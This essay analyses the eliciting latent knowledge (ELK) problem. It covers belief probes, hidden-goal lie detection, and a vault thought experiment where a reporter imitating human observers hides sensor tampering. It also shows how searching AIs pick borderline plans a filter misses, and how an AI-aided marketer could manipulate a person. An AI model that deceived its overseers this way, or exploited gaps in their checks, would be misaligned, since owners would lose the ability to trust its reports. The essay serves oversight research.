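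They argue that accuracy alone is not enough. Tests need settled facts, and for those, "true" usually coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners" or "true and easy to check online". They had earlier tested a *probe*, a small classifier meant to read a model's beliefs from its internal state. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is not enough either, because what most people believe can also be coherent. The same difficulty arises in the vault problem, where what an observer would believe can be mistaken for the truth.

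Other researchers look at behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

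log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b depend only on the prompt. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put a pair of answers in the right order 80–95% of the time, and they explained roughly 60–90% of the variation. Weaker models did much worse. Giving each case two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference, which suggests that a single belief was enough.

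This is good evidence that capable models give answers that are consistent with one another, and so that "belief" is a useful word for them. It would not detect a human simulator. If the owner asked a human simulator whether the diamond was safe, how likely a theft was and whether to send a guard, a single degree of belief z would fit all the answers, but it would be that of a person watching the footage.

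Smith and colleagues think that researchers lack the clear examples of strategic deception they need to evaluate detectors. They say a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Observers can guess an animal's goals, such as food or escape, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals are uncertain, its beliefs shift with the prompt, and its only actions in a conversation are more words. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, but telling it to "pretend" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. The uncertainty in this case is about what the model believes, since we know which company made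 it.

They also point out that the content of a belief can be indeterminate. A man who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, a predictor might represent that the diamond is out of the vault but not whether it is in a bag or a pocket. A reporter that named the wrong one would not clearly contradict what the model knew, but a reporter that said the diamond was on the pedestal would.

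*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by detecting "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, whatever it intends. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence of belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the fact, such as the output of a tool the model used. The model may state the fact once someone removes a pressure to deny it. Or the model may have had a low loss on training data that it could not have predicted so well without learning the fact.

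We can apply these kinds of evidence to the vault, though none was proposed for it. If the video or the plan contains clear evidence of the swap, people can probably see it too. Removing a pressure to lie won't help, because a human simulator answers as a person would whether or not that pressure exists. (A model that admits to cheating when asked is an easier case.) The third kind of evidence resembles the argument from prediction and has the same weakness, because a lookup table could achieve the low loss without absorbing anything.

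Their most relevant result also relies on the third kind. They compared a model trained to have a hidden goal with one that lacked it. Both denied having the goal in the same words, so the text alone could not show which denial was a lie. A probe reading the models' internal states flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This suggests that a difference in what models believe can be detected in their internal states even when their answers are identical. However, the researchers knew from the training which model had the goal, and nobody has an equivalent label for a predictor whose tampering people can't detect.

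### The failures that pass every test

The standards disagree mostly about unusual predictors. Here is how they seem to apply to four predictors that all forecast the fake's image correctly, when the reporter answers that the diamond is safe:

| How the predictor works | Christiano and colleagues' list | Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | Smith and colleagues' test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
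| Keeps track of objects and uses the diamond's location in its forecasts | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Simulates particles, among which a short dictionary finds the diamond | Probably knows | Unclear, since it may not use the diamond's location as such | Knows |
| Only an enormous dictionary finds the diamond | Disputable | Disputable | Knows |
| Looks up the footage in a table | Does not know | Does not know | Knows, if only behaviour counts |

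In the top row, the predictor handles robberies unlike any in its training. It represents the stone's location in the same way whether the question is about the bag, the scale or the fire, and altering that representation would change its forecast. It can also predict what people would say if they learned of the swap. If the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, that answer contradicts what the model knows by every standard.

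Under the worst-case standard, one plausible predictor of this kind is enough. To deny premise 4, a critic would have to argue that no capable predictor keeps track of things like diamonds, even though tracking them is an efficient way to predict footage of a room. The critic has a stronger case about the third row. If the most capable predictors turn out to be tangled in that way, a reporter could mislead people about a theft and no one could establish that the model knew about it. Christiano and colleagues expect arguments about what a model "really knows", but think the failures found so far do not depend on them. They would consider a method significant progress if its failures were open to that kind of doubt.

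## When tampering is a matter of degree

The argument so far has relied mostly on the quick swap, because nobody who knows the facts doubts that the diamond is gone. A critic can grant this and still object that meeting the worst-case standard is not enough. The owner would let an AI choose plans with the help of any reporter that meets the standard. If theft shades gradually into harmless change, the AI can choose a plan from somewhere in the middle, where the standard allows either answer, and the result might be almost as bad as a theft. On this view, ambiguity does not excuse the human simulator, but it makes the direct translator much less useful than it seemed.

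### From a false feed to a few neurons

The ways in which footage of contented people could mislead, as Christiano and colleagues list them, run roughly from the recording equipment inwards to the people themselves. Suppose the screen shows the residents of a small town enjoying a pleasant day, and that in every row of this table except the last the real residents are dead:

| What is wrong | Does the footage show what is in front of the camera? | Are the residents alive and content? |
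|---|---|---|
| The data come from somewhere other than the camera | No | No |
| The camera's photodetectors have failed | No | No |
| The camera points at a film of the residents | Yes, a film | No |
| Automata built to look like the residents walk the streets | Yes, automata | No |
| Actors play contented residents | Yes, actors | No |
| Tiny computers control some of the residents' neurons | Yes, the residents | Depends on the control |

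From the film row onwards, the camera works perfectly. People could argue about whether hiring actors counts as tampering with a sensor, but they would not argue about whether the residents are alive. So the vagueness of "tampering" matters little as long as the owner asks about the residents. A human simulator would report that they are well in all six rows.

The last row is hard to judge because "some of their neurons" could mean almost any number. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. If computers drove all of them, the resident would be a puppet, but nobody would say so if they drove one neuron for one second. The number of neurons doesn't explain what makes tampering a problem, though. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve directly, and surgeons treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes that change how parts of the brain fire, yet nobody regards these patients as puppets.

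The effect of the control matters more. Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as the explanation for Bob's answer of "7", but they reject "he learned it in school" as the explanation for his answer of "Paris" if a machine produced it. Many cases fall between these. Suppose Alice asks Bob whether he would like a walk, and he would normally say yes half the time. If the machines raise this to 51%, they have influenced his answer less than a sunny morning might. If they raise it to 100%, "he felt like a walk" is a poor explanation of his answer. Somewhere around 70% or 80%, people who know every detail could disagree about whether the choice was his.

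Christiano and colleagues argue that AIs do not need to give correct answers in ambiguous cases like this. They reason that if the world is going well, nobody has to wonder whether people are alive, healthy or happy, so if the answer is ambiguous, something has already gone wrong. The argument is partly persuasive, since an ordinary good future would not contain a town whose residents might or might not be puppets. But it only helps if doubt leads someone to reject the plan, and a reporter that answers yes or no may express no doubt. The worst-case standard allows it to say that the residents are content.

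### A search that prefers doubtful plans

Suppose a robber at the vault will leave quietly if he gets part of the diamond. The diamond is clearly still on the pedestal if he takes a sliver, and clearly not if he leaves only a chip. If he takes half, competent speakers may disagree about whether the diamond is still there, and the footage can look normal if the cut side faces away from the camera.

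Suppose an AI considers a million plans. In 9,900 of them, it fights off the robber and clearly keeps the diamond safe, at a cost of 10 each. In 100 borderline plans, it gives him half the diamond, at a cost of 1 each. The rest clearly lose the diamond. The reporter rejects those but accepts the borderline plans, as the standard allows.

The borderline plans make up 0.01% of all plans and 1% of those that pass. An owner who picked at random from the plans that passed would lose half his diamond one time in a hundred. An AI that picks the cheapest plan that passes will give away half the diamond every time. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone or knowing that the word "diamond" is vague.

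A more thorough search makes this worse. If the AI generates plans at random in the same proportions and keeps the cheapest one that passes, the chance of ending up with half a diamond depends on how many plans it generates:

| Plans generated | Chance that the chosen plan is borderline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

The reporter is the same in every row. An owner who tested it with a weak search would see almost no borderline plans and might conclude that they were too rare to matter.

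The human simulator does worse under the same search. Suppose 1,000 of the plans that clearly lose the diamond leave a convincing fake in its place and cost 0.5. The human simulator passes them, so the lowest-cost plan it accepts is now a complete theft. The direct translator rejects them, so the owner still keeps half the diamond.

One remedy is to accept only clear cases, which requires a filter that catches every borderline plan. The AI would then choose a plan that costs 10 instead of 1, which most owners would gladly pay to keep a diamond whole. But if the filter catches only 99 of the 100 borderline plans, the AI will choose the one it missed, because that is the cheapest plan that passes. If the filter catches each borderline plan with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it catches all 100 only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it catches them all 90% of the time. A filter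 can therefore be very accurate on average and still fail often when something searches for its mistakes.

In this example, making the filter too strict would do little harm. If it also rejected half of the clearly safe plans, 4,950 would remain at the same price. Strictness does more harm when every plan that works is unfamiliar. If stopping a robber with new tools requires a defence that nobody has seen before, an owner who accepts only familiar outcomes may reject it and lose the diamond.

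The Alignment Research Center faced this choice with its anomaly detector. It thought an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people in many cases, because people don't need to be able to follow the plan as long as the footage looks right for the usual reason. For some uses, such as catching a deceptive AI, it might be enough to flag anything new and have people look at it. But it said a method for the vault has to work in new situations too.

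With people, refusing every doubtful case can do clear harm. A rule against any outside control of neurons would deny a patient with Parkinson's disease the electrodes that treat her symptoms. The rule would need an exception for electrodes that do what the patient wants, but it can be unclear whether she would still want the same things without them.

The line between clear and borderline cases is blurred too. Suppose the owner decides that the diamond is clearly still there if at least 90% of it remains. The meaning of "diamond" doesn't change between 90% and 89%, but the AI gives a robber exactly 10%, because that is the easiest plan the rule allows. If the rule compares each day's stone with the previous day's, a robber who returns every night will have more than half of it after seven nights and more than nine-tenths after 22. The owner can stop the losses from adding up by always comparing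 the stone with the original.

The owner can also set the limit far inside the clear region. If he insists on keeping 99.9% of the stone's weight, the AI will still go to the limit, but he loses only 0.1%. A margin like this is the best answer to the selection problem, and it works well when the quantity can be measured and there are plenty of clearly safe plans. A stone can be weighed, but nobody can measure how much of Bob's decision was his own. For concepts like that, the owner would need an AI that could recognise where they stop applying clearly, which is a separate question.

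### Clear thefts that need another question

Once the owner learns about the bargain with the robber, he can ask a better question, such as whether anyone has removed part of the diamond. The answer is "yes" on every acceptable reading. The post *Is ELK enough?* argues that the owner may need to ask further questions even when nothing about the diamond is ambiguous and the reporter is a perfect direct translator.

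In its first example, the AI permanently feeds every sensor the data that sensor would have recorded if nobody had done anything. The real diamond no longer affects the footage, so tracking it doesn't improve the predictor's forecasts. The predictor still has to forecast the diamond on the screen, which behaves exactly as the real one would have if left alone. To save computation, it could use its existing model of the real diamond for this. It would then model only one diamond, which never moves, and a direct translator would report that the diamond was in the vault even if a robber had taken it.

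The post claims that such predictors would be efficient and accurate, and therefore hard to rule out in a worst-case analysis, but not that they are likely. By the criteria that Christiano and colleagues use for knowledge, the reporter has not hidden anything, because the predictor no longer represents where the real stone is. But this shortcut is safe only if the predictor knows the deception will last, so the owner can ask "Have the sensors been tampered with?" and should get the right answer.

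In the second example, the plan builds a new AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can tell that the footage will look normal, but not what the new AI will do. *Is ELK enough?* compares this with playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, whose next move you can't predict although you know that you will lose. The predictor may never work out whether the new AI tampers with the sensors, so it might give the wrong answer even when asked about tampering. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

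Each of these questions is vaguer than the one before it. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" has few borderline cases, and "Have the sensors been tampered with?" has more, as the table about the town showed. Almost any capable machine in the building could tamper with a camera, so "Could it tamper with them?" would rule out a good cleaning robot unless the owner specified how easily or how probably. He can make the question clear again only by predicting what the new AI would do, which the predictor couldn't do.

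A commenter on the post asked how this could lead to disaster, since an AI that doesn't know where the diamond is can't use that knowledge against anyone. The reply was that the part of the system that chooses plans, the chooser, may know things the predictor does not. Another commenter compared the chooser to a plagiarist, who knows where the text came from while a reader of the essay may be unable to find out. If the two parts shared most of their computation, the reporter could draw on both. The author agreed that the examples would not apply to such a design, and concluded that they show a difficulty for anyone without access to the chooser.

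Access might not help in the original vault. To keep things simple, Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI finds plans by brute force, trying one after another. Such a search contains no reasons for the chosen plan that a reporter could read. In the example with the million plans, the AI gave away half the diamond only because that plan was cheap and passed.

### An advertisement for paperclips

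Some harm might never lead to a wrong or even doubtful answer. A person could examine each day of five years of her life, learn every fact she has words for, and find nothing to object to.

Narrow elicitation is meant to distinguish histories people can understand from all others. The others include chance events and schemes that work for reasons nobody understands, and Christiano and colleagues concede that their reporter could not tell these two apart. It could still reveal that the happy people on camera are dead. But if such a scheme had gradually changed what living people want, the reporter would treat the change as noise, like the machines behind Bob's "7".

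They describe a person who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen carefully. The marketer wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, a standard example in AI safety of a pointless goal pursued to extremes. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She reached this conclusion through reflection, and no step in her thinking looks wrong to her. An AI that judges futures by what she concludes after reflection will count this one as a success.

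The example matters because of how Christiano and colleagues hope to use a working reporter. They think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to use powerful AI safely, since people could leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. In their sketch, the owner considers only the next 24 hours. She asks the reporter about them and chooses which possible version of herself tomorrow she would trust to decide next. She would probably choose a version that had eaten over one that had missed a meal. The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last one judges the long-run results of the AI's plans.

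A small mistake at each step could lead the chain badly astray, as the rule about 90% of yesterday's diamond did. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk and point out that people already run it, because everyone makes daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and hopes to end up somewhere sensible. But in ordinary life, a brilliant marketer is not usually steering the process using a powerful AI.

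Their remedy relies on manipulation being rare unless someone selects actions very carefully. They do not try to detect it, and would not even ask their AI to warn them that someone's neurons were full of tiny machines if the machines weren't doing much at the moment. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements, and in advance she had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the versions of her who saw a different one would consider a world devoted to paperclips a bad outcome. So the AI should average the judgements of all the versions whose situations looked equally good to her beforehand, instead of following the version that happens to exist.

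Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements and only the one the marketer chose has the effect. The viewer who saw that advertisement gives a paperclip future 100 points and an ordinary future 20. The other 999 versions of the viewer give the paperclip future 5 points and the ordinary one 60. On average, the paperclip future gets about 5.1 points and the ordinary one about 59.96. The AI would therefore bring about the ordinary future, even though the only viewer who exists prefers the paperclip future. Nobody needs to understand how the advertisement works to get this result.

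### When averaging goes wrong

The average protects her only if manipulation is rare among the alternatives. With the same numbers, the paperclip future wins once 408 of the 1,000 advertisements have the effect. A marketer who controlled most of what she might see could arrange that.

To avoid this, the alternatives have to include things the marketer could have done but did not. An AI that chooses among its own actions already predicts what would follow from each of them, so asking it about those predictions may be reasonable. It is harder to say what would have happened if somebody else had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues think an AI that anticipates an opponent must in some sense be reasoning about this, but eliciting the answers might be a further step beyond ELK. They consider it fairly plausible that this problem would remain open even after someone solved the narrow version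 of ELK.

The attacker may also be more capable than the owner's AI. Her AI can notice that one advertisement produces an odd result if it can work out the long-term effects of as many actions as the marketer's AI can, but it cannot help if it does not know that anyone is trying to manipulate her. Christiano and colleagues think the most likely case is in between, where her AI knows an opponent is searching for something but cannot follow the search in detail. They hope the rough reasoning it uses to predict the result would also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise, which they call plausible but far from certain.

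An unusual outcome can also be a good one. People are adapted to ordinary air, and a slightly different atmosphere might make them lose their judgement too slowly for any observer to notice. If most possible atmospheres did this, an average over all of them would treat losing one's judgement as the normal result of reflection and staying sane in ordinary air as an exception. Christiano and colleagues respond by making the average a presumption that other arguments can override, such as the argument that a situation closely resembles the conditions in which people have always lived. They don't want to favour the default, meaning whatever would have happened if nobody had interfered, because other manipulators may already be influencing it.

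The same difficulty arises for good arguments. Suppose one book in a thousand would persuade a slaveholder that slavery is wrong, and the others would not. An average over his reading would give that book little weight, just as Christiano and colleagues want to do with the advertisement. Appealing to familiar conditions does not obviously help either, because he approves of slavery under those conditions. Whoever runs the average needs a way to tell persuasion from manipulation, and people disagree about many real cases.

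The phrase "equally good" is also ambiguous. The method averages over futures between which the viewer is indifferent beforehand. If she slightly prefers funny advertisements, the marketer could make his the funniest, and on a strict reading there would be no equally good advertisements to average it with. A looser reading would include slightly less funny ones, but she has to decide how large a difference to allow, and there may be no fact about her preferences that settles it.

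Finally, making the owner easy to please might be simpler for her own AI than doing what she wants. Christiano and colleagues propose that the people who judge a possible future should never be the people who live in it, so that changing the inhabitants cannot raise the score. The judges may then disagree with the inhabitants for good reasons. Christiano and colleagues call the whole remedy their current best guess and say it will take much more work to assess.

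### Catastrophes that people would judge differently

A commenter on ARC's announcement of the report raised a related objection about the owner's judgement. ARC seemed to assume that in every case that matters, there is a judgement people would reach if they knew the facts. The commenter doubted that there is any single state of knowing all the facts, because telling a person the same facts in different ways can lead to different judgements, even in fairly ordinary cases.

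The critic objected that averaging people's opinions over different ways of informing them assumes that people are reliable on average. In some cases, people converge on a few sensible answers, and an average is fine. In others, they care how they come to a view and would call the simple average biased. Sometimes they don't converge at all, and an AI should then recognize that they can't judge the case well and give their opinions little weight.

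ARC replied that it only asks for an AI that never gives an unambiguously bad answer. An answer probably isn't unambiguously bad if there is some way of revealing the facts after which a person would defensibly agree with it. ARC added that ELK never involves asking how good an outcome is. It invited the critic to name a case in which people might judge differently but a wrong judgement by the AI would be a catastrophe.

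The critic answered that this amounts to a case in which people would sometimes make catastrophic judgements. Such cases exist, so some people agreeing to a plan does not show that it is acceptable. An AI might stumble on one without fatal results, but optimisation could push its plans towards the limits of human judgement.

The phrase "some way of revealing the facts" deserves suspicion. If each of 20 independent descriptions of a bad plan had a 5% chance of winning a person over, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Much depends on how strictly ARC reads "defensibly". If the reading were loose, a planner that also chose the description could easily find one that won the person over.

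Suppose a plan keeps a town's residents safe and cheerful by putting a drug in the water that dulls grief. People might approve if they heard that a public health measure had ended depression, but be horrified if they heard that somebody had drugged the whole town. Even people who knew every relevant fact could disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. But "Has anyone put a drug in the water?" and "Did the residents agree to it?" both have clear answers. The direct translator would answer both correctly, while the human simulator would report that the water was clean if the drug left no trace that people could notice.

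In many disputed catastrophes, the facts are probably plain and people disagree only about how to judge them. The human simulator clearly fails in those cases, so the disagreement doesn't excuse it. The paperclip advertisement is different because the plain facts are harmless. She watched an advertisement, thought about paperclips for five years and changed her mind. Narrow elicitation can't reveal anything more about this case, and the critic's objection is strongest here.

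The objection does not affect any of the five premises, since the quick swap is still a clear theft even if there are many gradations between theft and maintenance. It does cast doubt on the further hope that solving narrow elicitation would make powerful AI safe to use. Selection weakens this hope wherever the owner can't keep a wide margin, and subtle manipulation weakens it more, because the proposed remedy has gaps that its inventors point out.

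Christiano and colleagues anticipated some of this. They advise most readers not to rely on the hope, and to start with the narrow problem because that is sensible even if a harder one follows. Another commenter under the announcement described ARC's position similarly, saying that the way a belief depends on how someone came to hold it is a real problem, but one ARC is putting off while there are failures that don't involve it.

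It makes sense to take the problems in that order because the averaging remedy depends on the reporter answering honestly about what other versions of the viewer would think and whether those versions are really as they appear. If the reporter is a human simulator, it will describe as healthy and thoughtful any version who looks that way on camera, even one played by an actor, and the average will include the actor's opinion.

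## Whether an AI could stay within the clear cases

Christiano and colleagues compare keeping people safe to keeping the diamond safe. An AI can guard a diamond without determining what its owner should do with it, and they hope an AI could likewise protect people and give them time to grow wiser without determining what a good future would be. People would work that out later, perhaps over many generations, while the AI looked after the needs they already agree on.

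The AI would also have to gather resources and influence on people's behalf, so that they still have choices when they know what they want. It wouldn't need to forecast their wishes in detail, only to understand that future people would be unhappy to find they had lost control of their world. Christiano and colleagues list three assumptions behind this hope. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans for them. People must be content for AIs mostly to wait until people have decided what they want. Both the people and the AI must also be able to follow arguments about as difficult as those in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

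Narrow elicitation can't answer every question that matters. For example, people may not yet have the concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, so the owner leaves that question to wiser people. For now, he asks whether people have enough to eat and whether anybody has hurt them. The hope is that, as long as the world is going well, it will be clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, so AIs won't need to answer ambiguous questions correctly.

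The idea that an AI could stay within the clear cases is most convincing for "alive", though people have long disagreed about whether patients are dead when their brains have permanently stopped working but a ventilator keeps their hearts beating. "Happy" is vaguer. On any ordinary day, a town of 10,000 people contains many who are neither clearly happy nor clearly unhappy. If an AI rejected every plan that left anyone's happiness unclear, it would reject all plans, including doing nothing. The owner would do better to ask whether a plan makes anyone's condition more doubtful than it would otherwise be.

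People may also choose changes that make a good future strange. Someone might replace her failing neurons with electronic parts over twenty years, and people who knew every detail could disagree about whether she had survived. The AI that Christiano and colleagues have in mind would wait for people to decide about such changes before helping to bring them about. To know when to wait, it has to recognise when words like "alive" no longer clearly apply. When ARC asked for feedback on ELK, a group of researchers replied that nobody could automatically teach an AI to recognise this.

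### A reporter that never wrongly says yes

The group imagined that an automatic method existed for matching people's concepts with a model's internal computations. They worked out what else such a method would make possible and found those consequences hard to believe.

The problem starts with a question that has a definite yes-or-no answer in every case in some set C. A case is a plan together with everything the sensors record about it. Whoever sets the problem may reject imprecise questions and choose C to avoid ambiguous cases, for example by leaving out plans that grind the diamond to dust or split it into two pieces that both stay in the vault.

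C contains an *easy set* of cases that people can answer perfectly and recognise as easy. In the SmartVault, these might be the plans that use only one actuator. People label some easy cases, and the method must produce a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. A *conservative* reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may say "no" when the true answer is "yes". A *helpful* reporter says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, so it cannot reject every plan.

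The requirements treat the two kinds of mistake differently because a wrong "no" only makes the owner reject a usable plan, while a wrong "yes" can cause him to lose the diamond.

In the group's second example, a predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. This can be hard to tell because an essay about astrology may never use the word. The easy set contains essays written in a child's vocabulary. To translate well, the predictor may have to identify each essay's topic, and one of its neurons might be active whenever the topic is astrology. A reporter could then output "yes" whenever that neuron is active, including for essays that no child could read.

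Some predictors, such as a giant lookup table, contain no such neuron, so the group requires the method to work only if the predictor does "useful computation". That is the case when some simple function of the predictor's intermediate results would be a conservative and helpful reporter. The method then has to find such a function from the easy labels.

### Extending the safe region

A conservative reporter answers "yes" only when that is true, so developers can add any plan outside the easy set that gets a "yes" to their labelled data, as if a person had checked it. They then train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors or on a different task, such as predicting the bottom half of each video frame from the top half. The method finds a reporter in this predictor that goes beyond the enlarged set. An owner can still safely accept a plan whenever any of the reporters answers "yes",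 because none of them does so wrongly. Developers can repeat the process for as long as they can find suitable predictors.

Suppose a small vault has 10 switches, each on or off, giving 1,024 possible plans. People can judge the 11 plans that turn on at most one switch. If each round produces a reporter that is reliable for plans with one more switch turned on than before, the first round extends coverage to 56 plans and the second to 176. After nine rounds, the reporters cover all 1,024 plans, although people labelled only the first 11.

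The group claims that if developers can find a suitable predictor for every easy set smaller than C, the process can stop only when the reporters are right about all of C. Taken literally, this condition fails once only thefts remain outside the easy set, because no reporter could truthfully say "yes" to any of them. A small fix is to require a new predictor only while some safe plan remains outside the set. The process then stops only when the reporters say "yes" to exactly the safe plans.

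The group did not prove that the process would get that far, and a commenter showed how it might not. Suppose the easy essays have at most 100,000 characters, and developers improve their classifier with a silly rule. If an essay ends in a space, the classifier deletes the space and tries again. The first use of the rule adds essays of 100,001 characters that end in a space. The second adds essays of 100,002 characters that end in two spaces, and so on. Every round settles new cases, but none ever reaches an essay of 100,001 characters that ends in a full stop.

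The group accepted that a better guarantee might have to cover a proportion of the remaining cases. If each round settled 10% of the cases still open, fewer than 1% would remain after 44 rounds.

### The dog, the diamond and the paraglider

The group found no formal contradiction in this. Their doubt is about what a reporter would need to know to be right about every case in C. Some cases would be so unfamiliar that people would have to adjust their concepts to describe them. The group argues that people make such adjustments according to their goals, even if the concept, such as "diamond", is not about goals.

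At one paragliding event, people distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid licence. People could have grouped him with the licensed pilots because he could fly safely, or with the unlicensed ones because of the law. Both choices fit the facts, and which was better depended on what the distinction was for.

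In another of the group's examples, a robot operates on someone's pet dog and turns its whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and a body can generally use only one of the two. Nothing would be wrong with the mirrored dog's body, but it would starve because it could not live on any food on Earth. An owner who knew nothing about handed molecules would not understand why it died, and even an autopsy would show normal organs. Yet mirroring a diamond seems harmless, and so does moving or turning a dog. The group concludes that a system would have to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to tell which of these simple changes matters.

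A method must know people's values either to extend their concepts well to every strange situation or to know when to stop before the concepts fail. In both cases the developers supplied only answers to factual questions about easy situations, so the group asks where the knowledge of values came from. A fixed outer limit would not be enough either, because the method would have to stop even when it found an excellent match for the concept inside the predictor.

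The mirror examples are weaker than they look. A diamond's carbon atoms have the same arrangement as their mirror image, so a mirrored diamond would differ only in details such as the shape of its outline. A mirrored dog, however, would react differently with almost everything it ate. A system could therefore tell the two cases apart using physics and the fact that dogs need food.

The dog does not seem to be a borderline case either. The earlier test was to tell the owner what had happened and see whether he still hesitated. If he learned that his dog could not digest anything, he would hardly call it healthy. The case has a clear answer, even though he could not have labelled it from the footage of the operation. A predictor that forecast the next few weeks of footage would have to forecast the dog's decline.

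A different version is a borderline case. Suppose a factory makes mirrored dog food, and the dog thrives as long as deliveries continue. Some people would call the dog healthy, and others would say that an animal that depends on a single factory is not. The group's question about when to stop properly applies to this dog.

### Cases that should have been left out

Another commenter thought the group had changed the meaning of C. At first it contains only cases with a definite answer, but by the end it seems to include cases where the question makes no sense until someone decides what the owner cares about, such as whether he could still sell the diamond.

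The change matters because the argument assumes that developers can find a useful predictor for every easy set smaller than C, and this assumption gets stronger as C grows. If C contains only clear cases, the process would at best end with a reporter that is right about all of them. This is roughly the goal of ELK, and achieving it would be impressive but not absurd. If C also contains borderline cases, we never had much reason to believe the assumption, so we can conclude little from its strange consequences.

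The group could answer that the owner doesn't know which plans are in C. If he is considering a plan that nobody can follow, he can't leave it out for having an unclear result until someone or something notices that the result is unclear.

One proposal is to have the reporter recognise easy cases, answer some hard but clear ones correctly, and say "ambiguous" for the rest. An AI that chose only plans with a definite "yes" could keep the diamond safe without settling what counts as a diamond. Similarly, people could aim for a future in which certainly nobody is burning in a volcano, without first deciding whether each possible arrangement of molecules is a person.

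The proposal responded to the group's argument that anyone who rejects their conclusion has to give up one of three things: a true answer in every case, the ability to go beyond any easy set, or the rule against wrongly saying "yes". The group thought it hard to give up any of these without also giving up the automatic method. The proposal gives up the first, because it leaves borderline cases without a true answer, and it can also give up the second without much loss. A reporter can go beyond the first easy set and several larger ones, then stop once only borderline cases remain. The group's own definition allows this, since the method has to work only when the predictor does useful computation.

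The reporter still has to recognise borderline cases, and it would not learn to do this from "yes" and "no" labels alone. But people can easily describe some borderline cases, such as a robber who takes half the diamond, and label them as borderline. Whether well-informed people would disagree about a case depends on their values, but developers can find out by asking them.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that the model has already learned enough about people to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases. The group asks how knowledge of values could come from a small set of labels, but much of it could come from the far larger body of data that taught the predictor how people talk and behave. To use this knowledge well, the reporter would have to include the facts that matter to people when it describes a case. If it asked the model how people would react to hearing only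 that a surgeon had swapped the dog's left and right sides, the model might predict little concern. The description would also have to mention that the dog will starve, and only a reporter that already translates the predictor's state honestly can supply that fact.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

The simplest way for an AI to stay within the clear cases might be to notice when a case differs from its training data. In the paragliding example, suppose every pilot in the easy set was either both licensed and experienced or neither. A commenter suggested that a system could notice that the visitor has only one of these features and decline to judge him.

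The AI could not decline every time something was new, though, because nearly every new pilot would be unfamiliar in some way. If developers record 20 yes-or-no features of each pilot, there are more than a million possible combinations, and 1,000 pilots can cover at most about 0.1% of them. The commenter noted that the unlicensed pilots in the easy set might all happen to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, so the system needs some built-in preference for judging pilots by their licences rather than their names. Such preferences may be common, since some concepts are more natural than others. As evidence, the commenter cited image generators, which produce faces that were not in their training data and rarely produce anything else.

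Someone else in the discussion pointed out that generating faces is easier than judging them. A model that generates only faces may still score a picture of something else as a very likely face. Much of the score depends on how well the model accounts for random noise, so a smooth picture with little noise can score highly whatever it shows. An AI that searches for plans is more like someone showing pictures to that model and looking for one that scores highly.

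The group agreed that people need some way to detect the unfamiliar, but thought it would have to measure unfamiliarity in terms of people's values. A diamond in a new corner of the vault, for example, is unfamiliar in a way that doesn't matter. If a system treated every mirrored object as too strange to judge, it would be right about the dog but needlessly cautious about the diamond. That extra caution seems minor, but the group expected to find other examples like mirroring, each needing its own rule. Forbidding all sophisticated plans would avoid the need for these rules, but it would leave the owner behind less careful competitors.

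A method can extend its labels to some new cases without any knowledge of values. If the diamond is in the left half of the vault, for example, then it is in the vault. A commenter suggested that a method could always accept such logical consequences of its training data, along with whatever else follows from fairly weak assumptions, and stop there. This shows that a method can go beyond its labels and still have a rule for where to stop, but it may not go far enough. In the Alignment Research Center's example, tiny machines take the diamond apart and leave a shell, and nothing about that theft follows logically from the labels on clumsy thefts.

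### Whether repetition adds information

Several critics thought the whole process was impossible because the labels contain a fixed amount of information. Once someone has used probability theory to draw the best possible conclusions from them, training on those conclusions as though they were new labels can't improve the result. The critics argued that the process only seems to work because it treats the reporter's guesses as certain.

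The group agreed, and said that the intuition that repetition can't work was the reason for the write-up. They presented the process as an unwelcome consequence of assuming that a solution exists, not as a solution itself. But they did not think the point about information settled anything, because nobody knows how much the easy labels imply. The labels may contain enough to answer every question in C, in which case the rounds are steps in a long calculation. Similarly, a mathematical proof adds no information to the axioms, but it may take a thousand steps to find out what they imply.

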